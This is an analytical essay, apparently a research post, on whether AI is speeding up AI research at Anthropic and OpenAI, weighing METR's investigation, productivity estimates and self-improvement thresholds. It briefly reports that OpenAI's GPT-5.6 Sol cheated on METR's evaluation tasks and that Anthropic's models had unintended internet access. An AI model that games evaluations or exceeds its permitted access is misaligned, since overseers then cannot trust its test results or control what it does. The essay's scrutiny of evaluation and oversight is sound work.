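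Finally, some AI progress comes from using more computing power in training runs, which faster research doesn't directly increase. Redwood attributes about a third of progress to computing power and two thirds to better algorithms. In this example, a tenfold speed-up on most tasks makes research 1.9 times as fast, so overall AI progress becomes about 1.6 times as fast (2/3 × 1.9 + 1/3).

### What eight times as much code implies

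In *Because 8 ≈ e²*, Kwa uses the amount of code Anthropic's researchers merge to estimate how much more productive they have become. He assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times as much code then means √8 (about 2.8) times as much research output per person.

Kwa found that the speedup hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing, because researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. Economists measure this kind of substitution with an elasticity, σ, like the one for labour and compute.

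| σ between code and other work | Speed-up of coding needed to explain 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so an eightfold increase in merged code implies that AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, they will spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same increase. In the second case coding speeds up less but the extra code is more useful, and these two effects nearly cancel in the estimate of the overall research speed-up. For an M-fold increase in code, the effect of a small change in σ on that estimate is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M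 is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that.

The result depends much more on the value of the extra code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. If AI code is also 1.83 times as wordy, the estimate falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Researchers might also spend more time coding than is useful because it has become more fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5x, but says AI probably helps with other work too, which would raise the figure. He also says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

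### Kwa and Redwood Research

Redwood thinks it very unlikely that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. It guesses, with low confidence, that the real figure for Mythos Preview was about 1.55x. Redwood says that if it believed the 4x figure, it would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years rather than four years.

Redwood and Kwa both weight labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. The table applies these weights and Redwood's two-thirds share for algorithms to all three estimates of researchers' productivity.

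| Estimate | Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed of algorithmic research | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff (median) | 4x | 2.15x | 1.75x |
| Kwa | 2.5x | 1.66x | 1.44x |
| Redwood Research | 1.55x | 1.27x | 1.18x |

The gap between Kwa's and Redwood's estimates comes mostly from the value of code. To get 1.55x from Kwa's simplest formula, either coding used to be only about 21% of researchers' work, or eight times as many lines are worth only 2.4 times as much as before. In the second case, an average line would be worth 30% of what it was. That seems low for code that people review, but not absurd if much of it goes into tools and checks that nobody would have missed. Redwood was also responding to the survey in Anthropic's system card and didn't have the code count, so its guess might be higher now.

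Kwa estimates that researchers would have to become about 3.5x as productive to double the speed of progress, while Redwood estimates about 5.3x, even though both use the same weights. The estimates differ because Kwa means the speed of research, whereas Redwood means overall progress, including gains from larger training runs. Anthropic's threshold refers to AI capabilities as a whole, so Redwood's version fits it better.

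Both figures are far below Anthropic's own estimate, which implies roughly 40x. Redwood says its weights are uncertain and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress would take a gain of about 3.7x with a weight of 0.7 and about 21x with a weight of 0.3. Anthropic's 40x would require a weight of about 0.25, just outside Redwood's range. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its estimate.

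OpenAI's trade-off survey offers a rough check on these weights. If staff would give up either 40% of headcount or 30% of compute to keep their agents, and the weights on labour and compute add up to 1, labour's weight is about 0.41. The agents would then be making research about 1.23 times as fast, close to Redwood's 1.27x. But teams asked to give up 40% of their people would presumably start with those they could most easily spare. Extra staff are also worth less than faster staff, so the weight for faster staff, which Redwood and Kwa use, would be somewhat higher than 0.41.

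## Is AI progress itself getting faster, and is AI the cause?

Estimating the speed of AI progress from researchers' productivity requires a guess about how much labour matters compared with compute. A more direct method is to plot each new model's capability against its date, check whether the line has become steeper, and then look for the cause. METR did this inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the change.

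### Fitting a line to progress

The usual method fits two straight lines to the scores, one before a chosen date and one after. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes Anthropic's version, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In the simplest form, the two lines meet at the break:

before the break: score = a + b × t

after the break: score = a + b × T + c × (t − T)

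Here t is time, T is the date of the break, b is the old rate of progress and c is the new one. The result is the slope ratio, c/b. If models gained 12 points a year before the break and 23 points a year after it, the ratio is about 1.9.

Unlike a raw score, the ratio of two slopes doesn't change when the whole scale is shifted or stretched. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic pinned its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores slightly too high. That error matters for comparing Claude with other companies' models, but it doesn't affect the ratio.

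The answer depends on the kind of curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of progress, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. To test how well each curve predicted progress, it fitted the curve to the data up to some date, measured the error over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description was one line for older models and a separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast.

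Several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

The choice of baseline matters here, as it does for thresholds. METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it includes the earlier bend, which falls around December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. A company that gained 8 points a year until then and 16 a year afterwards would average about 12 over the baseline period. Its progress would therefore appear to speed up 1.3-fold after October 2025, even though its pace didn't change then.

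Counting only record-breaking models can also make a company that releases more often appear to progress faster. Epoch checked for this by drawing straight lines between releases, and its main conclusions held. Using release dates for public models and training dates for unreleased ones would make the end of the trend line too steep, because a company may release a model months after training it.

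The time horizon is a poor measure for detecting a recent acceleration because its newest values are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area of work, and records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. They also saw staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, according to passages that thezvi quotes. They interviewed about 15 people, but not on the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

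In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose how much they depended on redacted material.

Outsiders can assess the rate of capability gains better than the other findings. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, from Scripps News, quotes METR as finding about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building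 AI twice as fast* that almost every version gave a ratio of around two.

METR's overall judgement is also "about twice", but for a slightly different quantity, how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks in October 2026. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty in the slope and not whether the index measures the right thing. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the judgement, but some disagreed. METR had doubted a large acceleration because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary).

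METR is confident that training compute did not cause the bend. Anthropic's compute was growing, but growth at a steady rate produces a straight line on an index, so compute could bend the line only if it began to grow faster. The earlier estimate was 4.5 index points per doubling of compute. At that rate, a company that had been tripling its training compute each year would have to increase it about sixteenfold each year to go from 12 points a year to 23 through compute alone, which anybody with access to the company's records would notice.

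Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the company's reason for the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that explaining what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it. This is a reasonable worry if faster progress is dangerous, but the redactions also mean that the public has to take the most important part of the argument on trust.

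There is some reason to trust METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so evidence of rapid progress might have helped it with investors. But the same evidence undermined Anthropic's August risk report, which METR said in a separate review had understated the acceleration.

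### A steeper line or one big jump?

Much of the public argument is about Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend in April 2026. Todd estimates that the jump amounts to about six months of progress in two months, while *Over eight months of progress in two* puts it higher. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. According to Rodriguez, Ord gets a speed-up of only about 1.4x after allowing for this.

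A one-off gain can easily look like a faster pace. Suppose a company gains a steady 3 points a quarter, but six months after the supposed break it trains an unusually large model, which adds a one-time 6 points on top. Its scores at the start of each quarter are then 0, 3, 12, 15 and 18 points above their level at the break. The best-fitting straight line from the break rises 4.8 points a quarter, 1.6 times the old pace. If the company continued at 3 points a quarter for another year, the apparent ratio would fall to about 1.3.

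Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. If Mythos had been a lone jump, adding these later models should have lowered the ratio, but it rose. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the inclusion of the newer models. thezvi thinks that the released models alone could still support the argument for a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

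The change from 1.7x to 1.9x is small compared with the confidence interval, so "rule out" is a little strong. But Ord's figure still implies that progress sped up by 40%, so he disputes the size of the acceleration more than its existence.

Ord could also be right about the line and METR right about compute. A company's total compute might triple every year while it trains a much larger model only every second year. Progress will then look fast in any twelve months that include the larger model and slow in the twelve months after it. Outside Anthropic, only METR has seen the figures that would settle this. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

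### Was Anthropic just catching up?

Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores for Mythos to Epoch's scale to compare Claude with models from OpenAI and Google. On his chart, Mythos is well above the earlier Claude models but roughly on the trend for the industry. Claude had been substantially behind OpenAI's best models and was now narrowly ahead. A follower can often improve faster than a leader because it knows which methods work, so Claude's faster improvement might have nothing to do with AI doing research.

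Several sceptics relied on this one chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited it to argue that Mythos was not far off trend on a broader measure than the time horizon. Todd initially treated an external estimate on Epoch's index as if it conflicted with Anthropic's own scores, but a reader pointed out that the estimate was converted from those scores. So there was one set of results, and the dispute was about whether to compare Claude with its predecessors or its rivals.

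thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues for comparing Claude with its predecessors. Claude models had always scored somewhat low on Epoch's index for their real ability, and Mythos presumably had the same weaknesses. If it no longer scored low, something had improved by more than usual. This seems right as a way to detect a change at one company. For the question of whether AI in general is progressing faster, the comparison with rivals is more useful, because the frontier doesn't move faster when the company in third place reaches first.

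METR found that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, METR says this may be because Anthropic was catching up or because its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

Faster progress from catching up should also end once a company reaches the frontier. Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases stayed above trend. On Anthropic's index, the steeper trend continued through models trained after Claude had reached the frontier. But rivals were improving too, and some of them also have unreleased models, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's Model 4 was ahead of the frontier in October, or by how much.

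### What would have happened without AI?

Even if AI progress doubled, something other than AI could have caused the increase. Nobody can observe how much progress Anthropic would have made that year without Claude, so METR had to estimate it.

More hiring is one possible cause. Anthropic was already hiring during the baseline period, so new staff could explain an acceleration only if staff numbers began to grow faster or the new people were unusually good. METR could check for this because it had the company's staff numbers and records crediting particular advances to particular people. A large new source of training data could also speed up progress, but probably only for the next few models, because a company can collect the same data only once.

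The strongest alternative to AI as an explanation for the acceleration is a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks that hiring, data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. Reasoning models are a good reason to be careful with this argument, because one breakthrough can lead to a series of improvements. People developed these models when AI was contributing little to research, and on Epoch's measures they were still improving two to three times as fast as the older kind of model well over a year later.

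Some of those improvements have a natural end. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, takes a sizable fraction of compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold without buying many more chips, but a company that already uses half can't. So for a few years, progress may be faster than total compute would suggest, without any help from AI. METR saw Anthropic's compute for each area of training, so it should have been able to spot this too.

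A statement from Anthropic also counts somewhat against a large role for AI. In April, after interviewing the people involved, the company said that the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Those people were working with earlier, weaker models. Mythos Preview is a big part of the evidence that the trend got steeper, so people seem to have caused much of the acceleration.

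METR's conclusion allows for this. METR concluded that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration today. Its best guess for AI's share is about 80%, but it is very uncertain. If METR and Anthropic are both right, AI's contribution must have grown quickly over the summer while the effect of the earlier human discoveries faded. That is plausible, since much better models became available inside Anthropic during those months. But most of METR's reasoning for the 80% is redacted, so outsiders can't check it.

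The published reasons for thinking AI caused the acceleration are weaker. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but much else in AI was also changing in late 2025. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their areas considerably. One said they had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". People chose those ideas and Claude made them easy to try, which matches METR's finding that AI mostly helps as an assistant. There were also early signs of Claude doing research on its own in several parts of the training process.

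### What 80% implies

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be speeding progress up by a factor of about 1.67 (2 / 1.2). The previous section's weights, 0.55 for labour and two thirds for algorithms, give a rough idea of how productive researchers would need to be for that speedup. The table shows the same calculation for Ord's figure and for both ends of METR's range, keeping AI's share at 80%.

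| Total speed-up | Pace without AI | AI's effect on the pace | Gain in researchers' productivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 1.4x (Ord) | 1.08x | 1.3x | 2.0x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.7x | 3.5x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.1x | 6.1x |

METR's central estimate therefore holds only if researchers are about 3.5 times as productive as they would be without AI. Kwa estimated about 2.5x for the second quarter of 2026, based on the amount of code researchers merged. With better models by October, 3.5x is believable. It is much harder to reconcile with Redwood Research's guess of about 1.55x in April, unless AI became far more useful within six months.

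Anthropic's staff reported a far higher figure. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With the same weights, a real twelvefold gain would make overall progress 2.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate of the speedup from all causes combined. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers. At best, the polls suggest that the benefit is growing.

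The 80% also depends on how one divides the credit. Suppose a human discovery makes progress 1.2 times as fast, and AI makes it 1.67 times as fast again, for a total of 2. Taking away AI would remove 0.8 of the extra pace, or 80%. Taking away the discovery would leave a pace of 1.67, removing 33% of the extra pace. The two shares add up to 113% because each speedup increases the effect of the other.

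A more reliable method is to trace individual improvements to whoever made them. In April, METR sorted contributions to NanoGPT into human and AI ones, using the public record of each speed-up. At a company, this method would undercount AI's help with human ideas, but it would show whether the most important improvements came after AI got better, and it wouldn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity.

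### Is anything about to slow it down?

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR says that it isn't confident in the assessment, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

If METR is right about the cause, this is evidence against the strictest version of the compute objection, in which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. AI mainly adds labour, and it seems to have added a lot of progress. But the same result is much weaker evidence that progress will keep getting faster. METR's central estimate corresponds to AI making research about twice as fast, and in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, abundant labour could at most double research effort.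 A company near such a ceiling could progress at the same rate this year as a company at the start of a feedback loop.

METR gives several reasons why it might be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and automating more of the research could speed up progress again. It might also be overestimating the acceleration, because it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and there are reasons to think that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If so, part of the doubling is a return to normal. A company that would normally gain 15 points a year, but gained only 12 because of early mistakes, would show METR's ratio of 1.9 if it then gained 23, which is about 1.5 times its normal rate.

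Some informed people changed their minds after the report. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and says he was seriously wrong. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Both men were responding to METR's conclusions, so their reactions are not independent evidence. thezvi, who had already expected something like this, changed his view only a little.

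### Faster on benchmarks, faster at work?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the index it uses consists mostly of problems with checkable answers. Epoch warns that its own results are similarly limited, because companies have deliberately trained their models on programming and mathematics. WeirdML shows no acceleration, so even programming may not follow the general trend under unusual conditions.

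Naam bases his case against benchmark forecasts on OpenAI's and Google's records of AI at work. He uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not published anything as detailed. His evidence and METR's therefore cover different companies and different kinds of task, and both could be right. Anthropic's models might be gaining benchmark points twice as fast while the messier parts of research, such as choosing directions and judging results, improve at the old pace. The feedback loop would then be weaker than the index suggests.

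The index can also understate progress. METR notes that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. A benchmark that models have nearly saturated can't measure such gains.

Counting discoveries is one way to avoid this problem. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which examines public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have raised the rate of discovery. Nobody can train a model on the answer to an unsolved problem, and a new security flaw or a faster algorithm matters in its own right. Discoveries in algorithms are especially relevant to a feedback loop.

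Discovery counts are hard to interpret for other reasons too. The number of known security flaws could rise because AI finds many trivial ones, or because more people have started looking. Public records also leave out discoveries that companies keep private, which probably include their most valuable training methods. A higher rate of discovery doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving faster. If a company released one excellent model and then made no progress for a year, people could still use that model to make discoveries at a record pace throughout that year.

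## Has any model crossed a threshold, and who decides?

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic's threshold for AI research also refers to a doubling. But Anthropic decides for itself whether Claude has crossed that threshold, and OpenAI also rates its own models. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models were still below the threshold. In November, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, the lower of its two levels for self-improvement.

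### OpenAI's verdicts from June to November

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and said that none of them reached the High threshold for self-improvement. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon before the release, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the results for three ways of counting the cheating.

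| How METR counted attempts that cheated | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The first figure, 11 hours, is about a day and a half of skilled work, and the last, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold. An 11-hour horizon would support that conclusion quite well, but a 270-hour horizon would make it much harder to defend. METR must therefore have relied partly on other evidence. For example, it had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, which may have shown how the model went wrong on long tasks.

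GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It found the cause of 78% of the bugs in OpenAI's debugging test, below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it rated below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms.

OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it has deployed externally, which does not rule out that an unreleased model reached the level earlier. That possibility matters more for AI research and development than for biological weapons, because a model can speed up OpenAI's research as soon as the company's own staff start using it.

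OpenAI divides the five tests it used into two stages, according to thezvi. The initial stage includes the debugging test and KernelGen, and the secondary stage includes NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite and the revised MLE-bench. The secondary tests are closer to doing research than to helping with it, because the model has to train or improve another model.

Astra and Sol scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but thezvi notes substantial differences on several other tests. A developer that judged research ability from general capability alone might well have given both models the same rating. The small gap on the index is a reason not to treat Sol as harmless with respect to AI R&D. But any threshold will separate some models that are close together, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI drew the line in the wrong place.

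None of the five tests directly measures the help to researchers that the High threshold describes. OpenAI's poll asked researchers to compare its newest internal model with a mid-career engineer, which is nearly the comparison the threshold makes, and 27 of 28 preferred the model. If that model was GPT-6.2 Astra or a similar one, the poll supports the High rating better than any of the test scores do, despite the small sample.

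A High rating has not stopped OpenAI from offering a model to ordinary customers. OpenAI also gives a High rating for self-improvement to the version of GPT-6.2 that it added to ChatGPT on 23 November, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. Plus and Pro subscribers and business customers can use it.

### Anthropic's February report

In February 2026, Anthropic had the harder task of showing that a capability was absent. Its Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied on a survey of staff who used the model. It argued, roughly, that a model that couldn't do an entry-level AI researcher's job was unlikely to automate research in robotics or weapons development.

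METR reviewed the argument, with access to some non-public material, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

A small sample can't rule out much. Suppose a company asks a random sample of 15 staff researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 15 say no. The share of all staff researchers who would say yes could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. If one of the 15 never answered and the company counted the blank as a no, but that person would have said yes, the upper limit rises to 28%. METR found this kind of mistake in Anthropic's summary, which counted one missing response as negative.

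METR's other main objection was the one about acceleration before full automation, which even a much larger survey about replacing staff would have missed.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Its reasons, which Anthropic hadn't given, were its own evaluation of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report since the release that the model had automated research in a key field.

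The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence against full automation, because many people who wanted to automate their research had access to Opus 4.6, and anyone who succeeded would probably have said so. It is much weaker evidence against acceleration, which is gradual and would appear first inside AI companies. This argument also works only for models that people outside the company have used, so Anthropic could not have made it before releasing Opus 4.6.

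METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as Anthropic first sent it and one that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The second version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the conclusion inadequately supported. The corrected count still came from the same small survey. METR recommended asking more people, offering finer answer options and reporting other measures that would give earlier warning. For example, a company could ask researchers what share of last month's tasks they gave to the model and how often they had to step in, instead of asking only whether the model could replace someone.

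The argument deserves criticism even if its conclusion is correct, because a company will probably use the same kind of argument for its next model. A survey too small to detect a problem would look just as reassuring if the conclusion were wrong.

### The August report: faster, but not twice as fast

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger describes this rating as unchanged, though it appears to be higher than the "very low" rating that METR had reviewed. He also reports that Anthropic was less sure of the rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

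The central claim had also changed from replacement to speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic now acknowledged that Claude was making its research significantly faster, but didn't believe the research was yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Asking about speed is better because it covers the acceleration that METR had said was missing from the February report, but it is also harder to answer because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without Claude.

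Anthropic's claim that research speed had "not yet" doubled is in tension with the fourfold gain its own staff reported in March. Under Kwa's and Redwood Research's weights, that gain would slightly more than double research speed. For the claim to hold, either the staff were exaggerating or labour matters less to research than those weights assume. Anthropic believed both to some extent, but its claim depended on the size of the two corrections, which no outsider could check.

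The report was also out of date when it appeared. thezvi points out that it covered events only up to 15 July. A month's delay matters in an industry that moves this quickly. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October.

### Had Claude crossed the line by November?

Later estimates were higher. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5x or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By November, METR estimated 1.9x. METR also said in a separate review that the August report had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads METR's findings and Anthropic's policy as suggesting that Claude has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

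Whether she is right depends partly on what Anthropic means by a doubling. Its policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. If that baseline means the old trend continued, METR's central estimate of "about twice" would put Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, so the odds that Anthropic was above the threshold would be close to even.

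Alternatively, the comparison could be with what Anthropic would have achieved that year without AI, including progress from new staff and human discoveries. METR's central estimates would not meet this stricter test, because they imply that AI sped up progress only about 1.67-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace for AI to have doubled what Anthropic would have achieved without it. That is within METR's range, but well above its central estimate.

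The first reading fits the rest of the policy better, because Anthropic separately requires that automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. That condition would be almost redundant if the comparison already excluded every other cause.

Under the same condition, Anthropic could also argue that most of AI's contribution isn't "automated" research, because METR found that it came from people using Claude as a research assistant. That argument would be technically defensible, but it would defeat much of the purpose of the threshold, which isn't limited to full automation. Claude also does much of the engineering with little help, so part of the acceleration would count even under a narrow definition of "automated".

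Anthropic's last condition is that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, and The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic can also count a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. These points make Cotra's reading reasonable and perhaps slightly more likely than not, but METR's figures don't prove it.

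Anthropic did not immediately give its own verdict. In a response to METR that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He said Anthropic planned to publish an analysis within weeks that would cover where the company stood against its policy.

### Which arguments survive saturated tests?

The simplest way to show that a model is below a threshold is to show that it fails a task that any model above the threshold could do. This stops working when the test is saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot do a junior researcher's job. On a good test, 90% of models that can do the job would pass, and 10% of those that can't. A pass would raise her estimate that the model can do the job from 50% to 90%. On a saturated test,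 where the figures are 99% and 95%, a pass would raise it only to 51%. A failure would still be informative, but it would be rare.

Harder tests can restore the argument for a while. One such test, Anthropic's CoBench, uses problems from the company's past research. Another approach is to give agents unpublished research questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did, because nobody has yet shown that agents can reliably turn those into good papers. But such tests are slow to build and hard to score, and Sol's results show that cheating can spoil a test well before models saturate it.

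A company can instead argue that if a model had doubled the pace of research, it would have seen this in its records, as better models arriving sooner or more progress from the same compute. This argument doesn't depend on any particular test, so it still works once models have saturated the tests. But it is only as good as the company's monitoring, and Anthropic has missed some important things. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also didn't notice its models' unintended internet access until the events at OpenAI prompted it to check.

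Research speed is easier to notice than a faulty filter, because hundreds of people at the company think about it every day. But they can misjudge it badly, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Anthropic needed eleven weeks of outside investigation to get an independent estimate, which ranged from 1.3x to 3x. "We would have noticed" is therefore a strong argument against a tenfold acceleration, but a weak one if the acceleration is only twofold.

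This argument also covers only what a model has already done. A company might barely use a new model for a month, because it is expensive or because security staff haven't approved it, and see no effect on its research, even though the same model could greatly speed up the research of someone who stole it.

The third kind of argument relies on staff saying that the model cannot replace them. One advantage over a benchmark is that researchers can keep thinking of parts of their job that the model does badly. If people tend to overrate AI's help and still say that it can't do a colleague's job, their answer is also more convincing than it would be from sceptics. But people may be slow to admit that a machine could do their own work, and a researcher who last worked without AI two years ago may no longer remember what that was like.

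Staff opinion is more useful for judging whether a model could replace researchers than for judging how much it speeds up research. Most researchers can tell whether they would trust a model to run a project for a month. Whether models have made the whole company's progress 1.6 or 2.1 times as fast is something few of them can judge, because the answer also depends on compute, other teams and ideas that nobody had.

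The argument therefore has to fit the threshold. Google DeepMind's automation level, for example, concerns whether a model could replace a team, so a developer could rule it out with a hard enough test or careful answers from staff. The company's acceleration level concerns how the pace of progress has already changed, so no test of the model alone can rule it out. OpenAI's High level, which is in between, concerns how much a model helps individual researchers, and they can judge that fairly directly from their own experience.

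For a threshold like Anthropic's, the most useful evidence is now probably the trend in capabilities, together with records of who or what produced each improvement. A capability index can avoid saturation by adding harder tests as models improve. But METR's work at Anthropic showed that working out who or what produced an improvement is difficult even for people who can see nearly everything.

### Companies as their own judges

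Developers certify all of these verdicts themselves. They write the thresholds, choose the tests, run most of them and announce the results. Scripps News notes that most of what the public knows about AI's risks comes from AI companies, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

The reason for this is partly practical. McCandlish points out that most of the research happens inside frontier laboratories, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is going. To judge today whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, a regulator would need the training records, staff numbers and unreleased models that METR saw. This is a reason to give outsiders access, and McCandlish himself says that reviewers form a clearer picture when they have more of it, but it doesn't explain why the company should have the final word.

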